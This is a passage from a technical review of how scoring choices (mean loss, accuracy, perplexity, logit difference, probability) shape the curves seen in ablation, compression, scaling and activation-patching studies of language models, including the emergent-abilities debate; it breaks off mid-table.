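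*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) gives examples of tokens whose loss falls abruptly as models grow and others whose loss falls smoothly. It proposes that the smooth ones depend on many pieces of knowledge, which models acquire at different sizes. Even a single token's loss curve can therefore average over several abrupt changes. Under ablation, the loss on a token that depends on ten pieces of knowledge may rise gradually even if each piece is lost all at once.

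An average can even follow a different mathematical law from everything in it. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p_i)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. Yet earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often shrinks as a power law, $ak^{-b}$, which is far slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed both patterns in the same data, from models attempting 128 mathematics problems. Their explanation is the spread of $p_i$. If it is uniform between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate is

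$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. A problem with $p_i=0.5$ has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten. They proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of $p_i$ near zero is proportional to $p_i^{b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. So a small number of very hard problems determines the tail of the curve. In an ablation experiment, a few very robust items could similarly stretch out the end of a mean curve long after most items had failed.

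Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, give the closest example from ablation. They damaged eight language models in seven ways, including random neuron ablation and random layer removal, and scored 16 tasks in four answer formats. They corrected each score for guessing and divided it by the intact model's score. The result roughly followed $e^{-nh}$, where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is how fragile the task is in that format. Under random damage, $n$ was typically 1.5 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing it from a list, 2.5 times as large for writing it in a JSON template and 8 times as large for writing it twice. If damage leaves 90% of the intact model's corrected score for choosing, these ratios imply 85%, 77% and 43% for the other formats. The mean of the four would be 74%, which obscures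 how much they differ.

The tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within a model. Tasks with small margins in the intact model tended to fail first. But for individual facts, the original margin barely predicted which ones compression would remove (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.13), while survival under random damage predicted this well (0.58 to 0.71). The order did not hold for long-form tasks. These results show that tasks fail at different levels of damage, but they don't establish that any task fails suddenly, because each task's curve is an average over 300 questions.

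### Breakthroughs under a smooth training loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address the problem of items that depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and also by direction of movement in the network's weights. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $b$ one of a set of perpendicular directions. The change in loss on example $x$ between two checkpoints is approximately

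$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is how steeply the loss on $x$ changes along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. Adding up the terms for one direction over time gives each example a separate loss curve for that direction. For the directions, the researchers chose those in which the loss over the training data curves most sharply, computed at successive checkpoints. They then grouped examples with similar curves.

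They tested the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by position (thousands, hundreds and so on), but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. POLCA did:

| Curves used for grouping | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a breakthrough after the mean loss had flattened |
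|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The comparison on carries favours POLCA somewhat, because POLCA regroups the digits for each of up to 50 directions and the table reports the best group found. Random directions get most of the way to 97%. The choice of direction matters much more for late breakthroughs, although the test for these is lenient. Every curve has a point where it accelerates most, and the test checks only whether that point comes late, not how sharp the change is.

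The researchers also trained a three-layer model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. This group's loss along one direction dropped suddenly, while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. The models are tiny, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question.

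The score can be split by item in ablation just as it can in training. Splitting it by weight direction is harder, because the formula assumes small steps and removing a whole head or layer is a large one. But an ablation experiment already changes the network one component at a time, so the change in each item's margin at each removal can be used instead. Grouping items by these changes would show whether unrelated items lose margin together. A skill that a network learned suddenly might still fade slowly under ablation, so the timing seen in training can't be assumed to hold.

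### Failures that affect few items

Suppose an ablation raises the loss on 1% of tokens from 0.1 to 5 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability the network gives each of those tokens falls from 90% to 0.7%, so it has lost whatever skill they needed. Mean loss rises by only $0.01\times4.9=0.049$ nats, and perplexity by 5%. A slight disturbance that raised the loss on every token by 0.049 nats would have the same effect on both scores. A component that a rare skill depends on could therefore fail completely and barely change the loss curve.

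*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares a general score with a task-specific one in GPT-2. The task is to complete a sentence that mentions two people and stops just before the recipient's name. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", for example, the right name is Mary and the wrong one is John.

| Removed from GPT-2 | Perplexity on short stories | Mean logit difference, right name minus wrong name | Accuracy on names |
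|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| 30% of attention heads, at random | 140.1 | −0.71 | 36.4% |
| 30% of MLP neurons, by weight size | 74.6 | −2.48 | 17.7% |
| 70% of MLP neurons, by weight size | 18,934 | −0.69 | 42.2% |

Perplexity ranks the network with 30% of its neurons removed as less damaged than the one with missing heads, although it favours the wrong name much more strongly. Perplexity had still risen more than sixfold, so it revealed some damage, but it was a poor measure of the effect on this task. The specific score can also mislead. Accuracy on names rises as the share of neurons removed goes from 30% to 70%, because the network stops favouring the wrong name and drifts towards guessing.

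One remedy is to identify the examples that pruning affects. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers and flags each image whose most common predicted label differs between the groups. *As easy as PIE* (2025) applies this idea to text classifiers. Accuracy fell much further on the flagged examples than on the whole dataset, even at pruning levels where overall accuracy had hardly changed. Selecting examples whose labels changed produces some of this gap by itself. But the unpruned classifiers were also less accurate on these examples, which suggests that pruning mainly harmed performance on difficult ones.

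### Large margins that shrink unseen

When a network starts out very confident, an ablation can remove much of its margin while barely changing the log-probability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, point out that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an extra 9.22 logits (from 4.6 to 13.8 in log-odds), but changes its log-probability by only 0.01 nats. An ablation that reversed this increase would remove two-thirds of the network's margin but look harmless when measured by log-probability.

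Suppose two components each contribute 9.2 logits to a token that starts at 99.9999%. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.01 nats. Removing both lowers the log-odds to −4.6 and the probability to about 1%, which raises the loss by 4.6 nats. The second removal therefore increases the loss about 460 times as much as the first, whichever component is removed first. The two contributions are equal and additive in log-odds, but an experimenter looking at the loss might conclude that each component is a backup for the other, or that the second is a bottleneck.

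Log-odds do not saturate as probabilities approach 0 or 1, which is why *Forbidden Facts* uses them to study how Llama-2 obeys an instruction not to say a correct answer. But effects measured in log-odds do not always add up. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of many components together, the effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, although the two were close for small numbers of components. The other components' outputs were held fixed, so the excess must have come from the final normalisation and from the way log-odds combine many logits.

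### Gains that offset losses

An ablation can help some items and harm others. If it lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on 90 tokens and raises it by 0.45 nats on 10 others, the mean loss doesn't change, even though the mean absolute change is 0.09 nats.

Some neurons produce this pattern when removed. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that make a network's output probabilities more or less spread out, with little effect on which token ranks first. When they suppressed one such neuron in GPT-2 Small, which acts as a hedge, loss fell slightly on tokens the network already predicted correctly but rose where the network was confidently wrong. They therefore measured each neuron's effect by averaging absolute changes in loss. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from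 GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by over 3%, while mean loss changed by 0.1%. Kangaslahti and colleagues also found pairs of groups in the Wikipedia model where one group's loss rose and the other's fell along the same weight direction.

Accuracy can hide even more, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a given task. The median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. The most extreme of Singh's own experiments compared two 4-bit versions of one model on mathematics problems. 9.1% of answers went from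 right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy differed by 0.6 points.

*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) proposes reporting the preservation rate, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. If a network answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after pruning gets ten of those wrong but eight others right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. Its preservation rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

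Changes in token log-probability can cancel in perplexity in the same way. Dutta and colleagues observed that after quantization these changes look like symmetric noise, which doesn't affect the average log-probability, however large the noise is. This is only an approximation, because symmetric noise in the logits would raise the average loss. They recommend KL divergence, which compares the original and quantized networks' full distributions at each token and can't be negative, so a change on one token can't offset a change on another.

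### What to plot beside a mean

The most informative addition is a grid of logit margins, with a row for each item and a column for each removal. If the rows are sorted by when the margin crosses zero, sudden failures at different removals form a diagonal edge, and a sudden failure of all items at the same removal forms a vertical one. The grid has to show margins rather than correctness, because correctness is either 1 or 0, so any item that fails would show a sudden drop even if its margin fell gradually. If the experiment uses several random orders of removal, each order needs its own grid.

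When there are too many items to show in a grid, quantiles of the change in each item's loss are a good substitute. In the example where 1% of tokens fail, the median change is zero and the 99.5th percentile is 4.9 nats. Quantiles of the loss itself could miss this failure, because even before ablation a network predicts some tokens in ordinary text badly.

A histogram of margins at each step helps distinguish the remaining cases. If the margins start in a single hump, steady damage moves the hump gradually to the left, while a failure shared by all items moves it all at once. Staggered failures shrink the hump as a second one grows below zero. But a histogram doesn't identify individual items, so it looks the same if ten items swap margins with ten others. A scatter plot of each item's margin before and after the removal shows these swaps.

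To see how abrupt a typical failure is, experimenters can also align the items' curves at their failure points and average them, as Wang, Yang and colleagues did with tokens. If the curves are noisy, the average can show a sharp drop even when no item fails abruptly, because the alignment puts each curve's largest random drop at the same point. It is safer to locate the failure points with one set of prompts and draw the aligned curves from reworded versions of the same questions.

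## Re-analyses of scaling data: the dispute over emergent abilities

Most of the debate about metrics and abruptness concerns scaling, where performance is plotted against the size of a model instead of the amount removed from it. On some tasks, small models score no better than chance, but scores rise sharply once models pass a certain size. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether these jumps come from the models or from the scoring. The early tests used models that are now long out of date, so they matter here only for what they show about how scoring affects the shape of a curve.

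### The first curves, 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models stayed at chance, and only PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better. Earlier work had shown that cross-entropy loss, by contrast, falls predictably over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

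Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about metrics, noting that exact match on long answers can make gradual gains look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks they also measured loss, which improved among small models whose usual scores were still near chance. They considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jump on many multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answers.

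That argument is partly convincing. A model at chance on four-option questions gets a quarter of them right, so a quarter of its logit margins are above zero. If the margins are normally distributed, raising all of them by a tenth of their standard deviation lifts accuracy from 25% to 28%. The cut-off at zero therefore obscures progress at 25% less than exact match can near 0%, although a three-point gain might go undetected on a small test.

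### Rescoring the same answers, 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities more narrowly, as changes that are both sharp and unpredictable. To test their formula for exact match, they gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model, but token edit distance on the same answers improved steadily with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

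In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci doubt that these curves are as smooth as claimed. They point out that edit distance treats 2724 as nearly right for 4237 + 5487, although the sum is 9724. This is a good reason not to judge arithmetic by edit distance, but it matters less for whether the network's outputs changed abruptly, since the network produces its answers token by token. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. There are only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so neither side can say much about the shape of the curve between model sizes.

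An older result that Berti and colleagues present as a striking jump shows how much depends on the scale. The last column is a calculation that treats each answer as three tokens with independent errors:

| Parameters | Accuracy on three-digit addition | Implied accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy rises by 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the two smaller models and by 64 points between the two larger ones. Over the same two intervals, implied accuracy per token rises by 64 and then 44 points per tenfold increase, so growth slows on that scale. The metric explanation predicts this pattern, but the per-token figures are inferred from the accuracies, and confirming them would require the models' actual token probabilities.

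Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for jumps across BIG-Bench as a whole. They used an existing emergence score which, for results $y_1, \dots, y_N$ in order of model size, divides the range of the results by the typical step between neighbours:

$$E = \pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The percentage would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, because a very common metric will collect many jumps even if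 it produces them no more often than others.

One problem with the emergence score is that it depends heavily on how flat the curve is outside its largest jump. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is only 85/10 = 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100 that they attribute to Schaeffer and colleagues. They suggest that emergence scores from 20 to 100 might also count, which would still exclude their own example. If the first three models had scored 18%, 19% and 20%, the final jump would be the same but the emergence score would be 72. For the accuracy curve of the hundred-question network, the score would be infinite, even though every removal did equal damage.

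Another reason for caution is that, with so many possible curves, some would look sharp by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million). An ablation study has the same weakness if it tries many components, tasks and scores before reporting the steepest curve.

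To show that a metric alone can produce a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained one family of networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. The experiment shows that a cut-off is enough to produce a jump, but not that cut-offs produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

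### Replies, and the level of guessing

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. This is a reasonable defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it does not help a researcher infer from a curve how a network works, because a user's need for a fully correct answer does not show whether the network changed gradually.

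Two of Wei's other points bear more directly on the shape of the curves. When models had to transliterate words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, their loss also had a large kink, and on some tasks metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as exact match. Wei added that nobody had yet shown that smooth scores from small models could predict when exact match would rise in larger ones. Barez and colleagues have since made some progress with a method that fine-tunes small models on a task, measures how much earlier the ability then appears, and extrapolates to models trained with up to four times as much compute.

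Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) changed the horizontal axis to training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on twelve datasets. Results from all three models fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (the MMLU exam, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

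For the two exams they repeated the analysis with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same tipping point. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a perfect answer. For one question it equals

$$B = 1 - 2p_c + \sum_v p_v^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct option and the sum covers all the options. Lower is better. Giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 yields $1 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, so a model needs a lower score than that to beat guessing. A model that knows nothing, but puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others, averages 1.02. It could improve from 1.02 to 0.75 merely by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues did see the Brier score improve before the tipping point, but only at levels no better than guessing.

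In another 2023 result, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on tasks where its performance had jumped suddenly under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This result is weakened because a smooth improvement in the Brier score is evidence of gradual learning only where the score is already better than guessing. The sample was also small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and note that one did not look emergent even under the original metric. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, concludes that a score's meaning depends on the relevant baseline as well as on whether the score is continuous.

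Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden leap, since performance climbed gradually once it began to rise. Saturation is unlikely to explain the flat part, because the score is quite sensitive there. When the correct option has a probability of 25%, raising its log-odds by 0.1 raises the probability by 1.9 points. But an exam score can stay flat while knowledge grows if the model hasn't yet learned to answer in the required format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes jumps on MMLU to this. The maths problems have no lettered options but have the same tipping point, which suggests that format isn't the full explanation. However, the checks with continuous scores covered only the two exams.

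If the format explanation is right, ablating the components that handle lettered options could reduce accuracy on every exam question to chance at once while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. The abrupt drop would be real and would come from a shared mechanism, but that mechanism would handle the test's format rather than its subject matter.

### Differences between training runs, 2025

Most scaling curves include only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs solved the longer sums and others failed almost completely, with few in between. A curve drawn from one run per size will jump if one point comes from the failing group and the next from the successful group.

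To check whether exact match had created the two groups, they replaced it with the worst loss on any token of an answer, averaged over the set of test answers $X$:

$$\text{worst-token loss} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \max_i\, \ell_i(x),$$

where $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of answer $x$, given the correct tokens before it. This keeps exact match's requirement that every token be right but removes the cut-off. If the worst loss in an answer is below $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, every correct token has a probability above one half, and greedy decoding must reproduce the answer. A mean would dilute a single bad token: nine tokens at 0.01 nats and one at 5 have a mean loss of 0.51 but a worst loss of 5. The runs still formed two groups under the new score.

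The same data can look both abrupt and gradual because the runs fall into groups. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successful runs became the majority. An earlier change was also abrupt. No one-layer network could solve the longer sums, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. A curve based on a single run at each size would probably not have shown this earlier change and would have put the threshold at a larger size.

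Worst-token loss has two weaknesses that matter for ablation. Its curve can bend when a different token becomes the worst, even if each token's loss changes smoothly. Like any loss, it also saturates, which can make one group of networks look like two. Suppose a set of networks makes a single two-way choice, and their margins form one hump with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 6. About 11% of the networks would have a loss below 1 nat, under 5% would be between 1 and 2, and nearly 7% would be between 7 and 8. A histogram of the losses would have two peaks, because all margins well above zero give losses near zero. Plotting the margins of the addition networks could rule this out.

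Saturation is a less likely explanation for their experiment with a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained the copies on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored close to 0% because they failed to answer in the right format, while others scored 25% or more. The MMLU losses also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). Models that score around 25% give the right answers probabilities well below 1, so their losses should still respond to changes in the logits. The copies' training losses had one smooth peak, so the split was specific to MMLU. All the copies of a model three times as large, trained on the same mixture, scored around chance or better.

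### Where the reviews stood in 2026

By late 2026 most reviewers had settled on an intermediate position. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during single training runs. They cite a score that subtracts the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th, to measure how much a model gains from the extra context. This score changes abruptly during training, in the same short period when induction heads form (attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text), while overall loss shows only a small bump.

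Berti and colleagues describe further evidence for and against abrupt jumps. One group of researchers mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in validation loss, both as models grew and as the share of biographies increased. Another analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard and 4,569 from a later version, and found gradual curves on all twelve benchmarks. The second result is weaker evidence against jumps than it may seem from the number of models, because pooling model families that jump at different sizes could hide the jumps.

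Accounts differ in how much weight they give the replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested and repeats the 2023 explanation that jumps in accuracy correspond to smooth power laws in loss. Zhao's monograph proposes a higher standard of proof, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, test items and prompt, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it. Berti and colleagues go further, adopting the view of three complexity researchers that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle the question without evidence of a compact internal mechanism. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei listed have never been tested for such a mechanism.

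Even a continuous score can change sharply without a sharp change in any one component. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to act as induction heads. The heads' contributions were largely additive, yet together they produced a sharp rise in performance. Something similar happens in grokking, where a network's loss on unseen examples drops long after it has memorised the training set. Measurements inside networks that learned modular arithmetic show the general solution forming gradually during the long plateau before the drop.

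### Why the argument does not transfer directly to ablation

According to the metric explanation, loss changes smoothly along the horizontal axis, and the metric makes that change look like a jump. For scaling, Schaeffer and colleagues state the smooth change in loss as a premise, and it is supported by scaling laws based on many measurements of how loss falls with size, data and compute. There is no comparable law for how loss changes as parts of a network are ablated.

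| | Scaling curve | Ablation curve |
|---|---|---|
| Each point | a separately trained model | one trained network with more removed |
| Order of the points | fixed by size or compute | chosen by the experimenter |
| Usual horizontal axis | logarithmic | linear |
| Loss along the axis | known to fall smoothly | has to be measured |
| Random variation | initial weights and order of training data | order of removal and replacement values |

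A plausible reason for the difference is that training adjusts every model on a scaling curve to minimise loss, whereas an ablated network gets no such adjustment unless the experiment includes healing. Its later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training, and nothing limits how much the loss can rise at the next removal. Suppose that accuracy falls from 95% to 5% in one step. The typical margin might have gone from 0.5 to −0.5, a small change that happened to cross the cut-off, or from 8 to −8, a collapse. The known behaviour of loss makes a small change the more natural guess on a scaling curve, but on an ablation curve the only way to tell which occurred is to measure the margins.

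Berti and colleagues describe compression experiments in which performance collapses beyond a certain point, though larger models tolerate more compression before this happens. Compression damages a trained network, so these results are closer to ablation than to scaling. The choice of metric could explain this apparent cliff too, unless the underlying margins or losses collapse at the same point.

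In a scaling study, parameter count fixes the order of the models, but in an ablation study the experimenter chooses both the order and the unit of removal. A claim that damage is sudden therefore needs to specify both.

One way round this would be to plot task scores against the damaged network's loss on ordinary text, as Du and colleagues did with intact models. If every kind of ablation gave the same curve, the loss alone would predict the task score, whatever the order of removal. The GPT-2 experiment by Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggests that this won't work in general, because perplexity and accuracy on names ranked the damaged networks differently. Equal loss seems to imply similar abilities in models trained the same way, but there is little reason to expect this of networks with different parts missing.

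One clear advantage of ablation is that, if the removal method and the decoding are deterministic, any change in a question's margin comes from the ablation, because neighbouring points on the curve share all their remaining weights. An experimenter can therefore follow each question through the whole curve. Neighbouring points on a scaling curve differ in random seed as well as size, so a change on a single question could come from either.

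The experimenter still learns about only one trained network. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to turn statements into questions, which a network can learn to do using either a general grammatical rule or a simpler rule based on word order. Among six-layer networks trained on the same mixture of data, most followed the grammatical rule on every test sentence, but some never did. Ablation might cause an abrupt drop in performance in one of these networks and a gradual decline in another, so a claim about what such networks generally learn would need ablation curves from several seeds.

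## Controlled comparisons: one intervention, several scores

A researcher can compute several scores from the outputs of a single intervention on a network. The network, prompts and intervention are the same for every score, so any disagreement must come from the scores themselves. Most published comparisons of this kind use activation patching, a technique related to ablation that copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

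### How activation patching works

The experimenter picks two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris") and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Rome"). The procedure is then:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record its logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
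3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored clean value.
4. Compare the answers from the second and third runs. The difference is the patching effect.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is enough to restore the answer. The reverse, noising (resample ablation), tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If an answer needs both components A and B, noising either one destroys it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, denoising one restores the answer, but noising only one does no harm.

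The direction of the intervention also affects where a score saturates. A plot of the right answer's probability starts at the flat bottom of the S-curve for denoising, because the answer is initially improbable, and near the flat top for ablation, because it is initially probable.

### Probability and logit difference can disagree about location

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested an earlier hypothesis that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and denoised the MLP layers five at a time, at each token position. They scored every patch by the change in the right answer's probability and by the share of the logit difference it restored:

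$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

To compare positions, they summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided the result by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
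|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its encoding | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, both scores rank the last token first, but only probability makes it look dominant. When noise is used instead, the two scores give different rankings.

A likely reason is that probability exaggerates large effects when the answer starts out improbable. If "Paris" begins at 1%, a patch that adds 1 to its log-odds raises its probability by 1.7 percentage points, and a patch that adds 3 raises it by about 16. The second patch's effect is three times as large in log-odds but more than nine times as large in probability. Noise may add a second discrepancy, because it doesn't push the network toward "Rome" in particular, yet the logit difference still measures "Paris" against "Rome".

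The choice between noise and a replaced subject also affected the results. In the same network, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject, whichever score was used.

A component can also go undetected when its effect is measured by probability. On the name-completion task from Faumi and Sumanathilaka's experiment (indirect object identification, or IOI), GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. After they swapped one name in the prompt, the right name had a probability of 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. One of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, most of the possible fall, but the cut-off for detection was 2.7. They did detect this head with logit difference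 and with KL divergence. When they replaced all the names, the right name's probability was 0.05%, and they detected both heads with logit difference but neither with probability. Ablation should have the same problem when the right name's probability is near 100%, because removing a harmful head can hardly raise it.

Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against probability, but there is a reasonable case for using it alongside logits. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched language models as they answered multiple-choice questions and plotted the results in both logits and probabilities. They chose logits because these show which components demote an option, and because each component adds to them directly. But a raw logit can rise because every logit in the vocabulary rises. Probabilities show whether an option has gained on all the other tokens, and researchers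 can compare them between models whose logits have different scales. Logit difference also corrects for a rise shared by every logit, but it ignores all tokens outside the chosen pair.

### One prompt scored four ways

Heimersheim and Nanda plot four scores for a single patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The scores are the correct answer's rank, probability and log-probability, and the logit difference. The rank jumps at around layer 15, when the correct answer's logit overtakes those of the last few competitors, but does not reflect any of the other changes. Probability rises sharply at around layer 17, where logit difference rises only modestly. After that, probability and log-probability flatten out. Someone looking for the decisive layer would pick layer 15 from the rank and layer 17 from the probability, and would have less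 reason to single out any layer from the logit difference.

The surge results from the baseline. They estimate that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed. Rank has the same fault as accuracy in the hundred-question example, because it reflects only the component that happens to push the answer past a competitor.

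Log-probability has two weaknesses besides saturation. It can't distinguish a component that favours Mary from one that favours names in general, and it rises in the same way whether the network promotes the right answer or suppresses its rivals. Logit difference avoids the first weakness because a boost to both names cancels out. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when scores conflict, although they recommend computing several.

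They also warn that logit difference can improve when a patch breaks the network. Suppose that in the corrupted run "Rome" has a probability of 90% and "Paris" 1%, giving a logit difference of −4.5, and that the clean run reverses these probabilities, giving +4.5. A patch that makes every token equally likely brings the difference to zero, so it appears to close half the gap between the runs, although the probability of "Paris" has fallen from 1% to about 0.002%. Checking the log-probability of each answer separately would expose this. The equivalent mistake in an ablation experiment is to interpret a logit difference of zero as the loss of one specific piece of knowledge when the network can no longer produce sensible text at all.

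Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy useful in confirmatory experiments, where the researcher already has a hypothesis about which components perform a task, patches everything else, and checks whether the network still gets the answers right. The expected result is close to yes or no, and all reasonable scores should agree. They recommend continuous scores for exploratory work, which aims to give each component partial credit. Inferring a mechanism from the shape of an ablation curve is closer to exploration, because the inference depends on the intermediate values.

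### Large effects that flip few answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored each of their patches with one continuous and one thresholded measure. They worked on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, which prefers the right name by an average of 3.5 logits, or odds of about 33 to 1. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, and aimed to make the network choose the wrong name. The continuous measure was the fractional decrease in logit difference,

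$$1 - \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}}},$$

averaged over prompts, and the thresholded one was the share of runs in which the network predicted the wrong name. Some patches replaced a component's whole output, and others changed it along a single direction, which affects one dimension out of hundreds or thousands.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
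|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
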